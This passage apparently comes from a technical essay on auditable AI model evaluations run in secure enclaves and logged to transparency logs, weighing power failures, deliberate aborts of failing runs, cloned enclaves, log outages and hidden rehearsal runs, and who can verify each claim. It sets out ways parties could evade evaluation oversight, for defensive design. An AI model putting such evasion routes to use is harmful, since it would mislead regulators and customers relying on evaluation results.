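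The host says the power failed at 09:52, which fits. If the electricity supplier's records showed that the power cut happened at 11:10, the host's explanation would be false, and the regulator could prove it with those records and the cosignatures.

These bounds apply to the enclave's contact with the log. The enclave itself may have kept running, since the host could unplug the network and leave the model working. That would not produce a usable result, because the key holders refuse to release results for a run logged as aborted.

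A timestamp authority, a service that signs the hash of a document together with the current time, can provide a second source. *RFC 9921* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert) defines a standard way to attach such a timestamp to a signed statement. The timestamp shows that the statement existed by a certain time, but not how much earlier someone wrote it. When the log is down, the host could still use a timestamp to prove that its abort report already existed that morning.

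### The same evaluation under five conditions

#### A power failure

If the power really failed at 09:52, the log contains the entries in the table. Either owner can prove to the regulator that run 1 opened with the agreed commitments and that contact ended between 09:30 and 10:05. The host can prove to anyone that it had reported the abort by 10:25. To prove that the power failed, the host needs outside evidence, such as the supplier's records or reports from other customers with machines in the same building.

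The regulator can also decrypt the scores in the progress signals. Suppose signal 3 shows 164 correct answers out of 200, slightly above the 80% needed to pass. The model owner had no obvious reason to stop the run, though the test owner might have had one if it wanted the model to fail. If only one machine lost power, there may be no independent record of the outage, and the cause of the abort stays uncertain.

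#### A party that stops a failing run

Suppose signal 3 shows 148 correct answers out of 200, or 74%. To pass, the model would need 252 of the remaining 300, or 84%. If the remaining items are about as hard, the chance of a pass is below 1 in 10,000. The model owner can't decrypt the signal, but it may still learn what the signal shows through a software flaw or from a host that watches how the machine behaves.

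If the model owner uses the software's stop command, the enclave signs an abort entry naming the model owner, which the test owner can show to anyone. A more careful model owner would instead ask the host to cut the power. The log would then look the same as after a genuine power failure, apart from the encrypted scores. Those scores would give the regulator evidence of a motive, but not proof that the power cut was deliberate, since genuine power failures also interrupt failing runs.

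Repeated aborts provide more evidence. If a model passes half its runs, about half of all genuine power failures will interrupt a run that would have failed. If the model owner is cheating, nearly all deliberate stops will do so. An aborted run is therefore about twice as likely to have been failing if the stops are deliberate, and three aborted runs in a row are about eight times as likely to have all been failing.

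If a weak model passes only 20% of its runs, 80% of genuine power failures would interrupt a failing run. Three aborts of failing runs would then be only about twice as likely if someone stopped them deliberately as if the power failures were genuine (1.25^3 ≈ 1.95). The scores are therefore weakest as evidence of deliberate stopping when there is the most reason to hide a model's results. Whatever the motive, the log still records the number of attempts, and the agreement limits attempts to three.

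#### A cloned enclave

The host might start two copies of the approved software, but each would have its own key and need its own opening. The owners sign an opening for E1 only, so the other copy never receives the keys to the model or the test items. Each owner can prove to the regulator that the log contains only one opening with that owner's signature.

A host that has broken the hardware's protection could copy a running enclave together with its private key. If both copies wrote to the log, they would produce two entries with the same number but different contents, both with valid signatures from E1. Anyone could verify the contradiction. It would prove that someone had copied the enclave or stolen its key, but not who did it.

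A careful host would let only one copy reach the log. If the host could also read the copies' memory, it could compare their scores and keep the better one, and the log would look normal. Deriving random numbers from the log would remove most of the difference between the copies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but then a single broken enclave would be enough to leak the secrets.

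#### A log outage

Suppose the log stops accepting entries at 09:40 and returns at 10:50. The enclave keeps running the test, signs its signals at the usual times and holds them in memory. Signals 3 to 7 enter the log at 10:50, and the run closes at 11:00 as planned. When the enclave signed those signals, the newest checkpoint it had seen was from 09:30. Witness times therefore show only that it signed all five between 09:30 and 10:50, and a reader can't rule out that the host paused the enclave for part of that period.

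The host could also cheat when the log returns, because more than two signals are missing and it could report an abort before the enclave submits them. The agreement should give the enclave some time after an outage, perhaps half an hour, before anyone else may end the run.

If the log stays down past 15:00, the run counts as aborted, and the parties may argue about who was to blame. Any of them can check whether the witnesses cosigned new checkpoints during the supposed outage. If they did, the log was working for somebody, but this doesn't prove that the host lied, because the log's operator may have refused only this enclave's entries. *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software Trillian, says that nobody can prove a log withheld inclusion proofs from them, and that such complaints are likely to require human judgement. Requiring entries in only two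 of three logs would avoid most of these disputes.

#### A run outside the system

The two owners might run the whole test on an ordinary server the week before, fix whatever goes wrong, and then register their agreement. The log would be complete and consistent, with the official run as number 1, and nobody could discover the rehearsal from it. Either owner might be able to prove the rehearsal to the regulator with its own messages and files, but would have to admit taking part.

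One owner can't do this alone, because it doesn't have the other's secret. The model owner can still practise on its own similar items as often as it likes. If the model is already on sale, the test owner can try its items through the public service, as long as it is willing to expose them. Kamimura accepts the same limitation for refusals, since a service that bypasses the log leaves no record there.

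### Who can verify each claim

Under Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a claimant makes a signed claim and a believer acts on it. A verifier checks claims and reports false ones to an arbiter, who can do something about them. Every claim must be falsifiable, meaning that someone could in principle show it to be false. If a claim has several parts, each part needs someone who can verify it.

Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of a phone maker that logs its software updates. Each entry contains three claims: the update has a particular hash, no other update has the same version number, and the software is free of malware. The maker's security team can check the hash and the version number, while an outside security company looks for malware.

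The main believers in the evaluation log's claims are the regulator and the model's customers, who rely on at least eight claims when they accept the result.

| Claim | Claimant | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave runs the approved software | The chip's maker, through the attestation | Both owners, by comparing measurements, if nobody has extracted the chip's keys |
| The tested model is the one on sale | The model owner | The regulator, if the owner opens the commitment and provides access to the product |
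| This is the second run | The enclave | Anyone who can read all the entries |
| The log has a single history | The log's operator | The witnesses, and the mirrors that hold full copies |
| A power failure ended run 1 | The host | Nobody from the log alone |
| The score is correct | The enclave | Both owners together, by repeating the run exactly |
| Both owners received the key to the result | The key holders | Each owner |
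| No other runs took place | Both owners | Nobody |

The claim about the power failure needs outside evidence. The agreement could name someone who can provide it, such as the electricity supplier or an inspector. It could also require the host to identify the machine, the power supply and the time of the failure. A report of only "hardware fault" is almost impossible to disprove, so it doesn't meet Trillian's requirement. In such cases the log should record the cause as unknown.

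Nobody can verify that no other runs took place, so the owners should not claim it. They can instead state that the published result comes from the second run of a registered evaluation, a claim that readers can check.

Even that check requires reading every entry in a shared log, as transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains. A regulator who looked up only one evaluation's identifier would miss an earlier evaluation of the same model under another identifier. The commitments hide which model each entry refers to, so the regulator also needs the owners to open them.

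Trillian's documentation distinguishes between believers who verify a claim before acting and those who act first and rely on someone to check later. The owners need to verify an enclave before they approve it, because they can't take back a secret once they have sent it. A regulator can accept a result and finish checking afterwards, as long as it can still withdraw its approval. TrustFabric's guide warns that phones will keep installing an update already found to be malicious if nobody acts on the discovery. The owners' agreement should therefore name an arbiter and state what happens to a published result if a verifier later finds an unexplained run.
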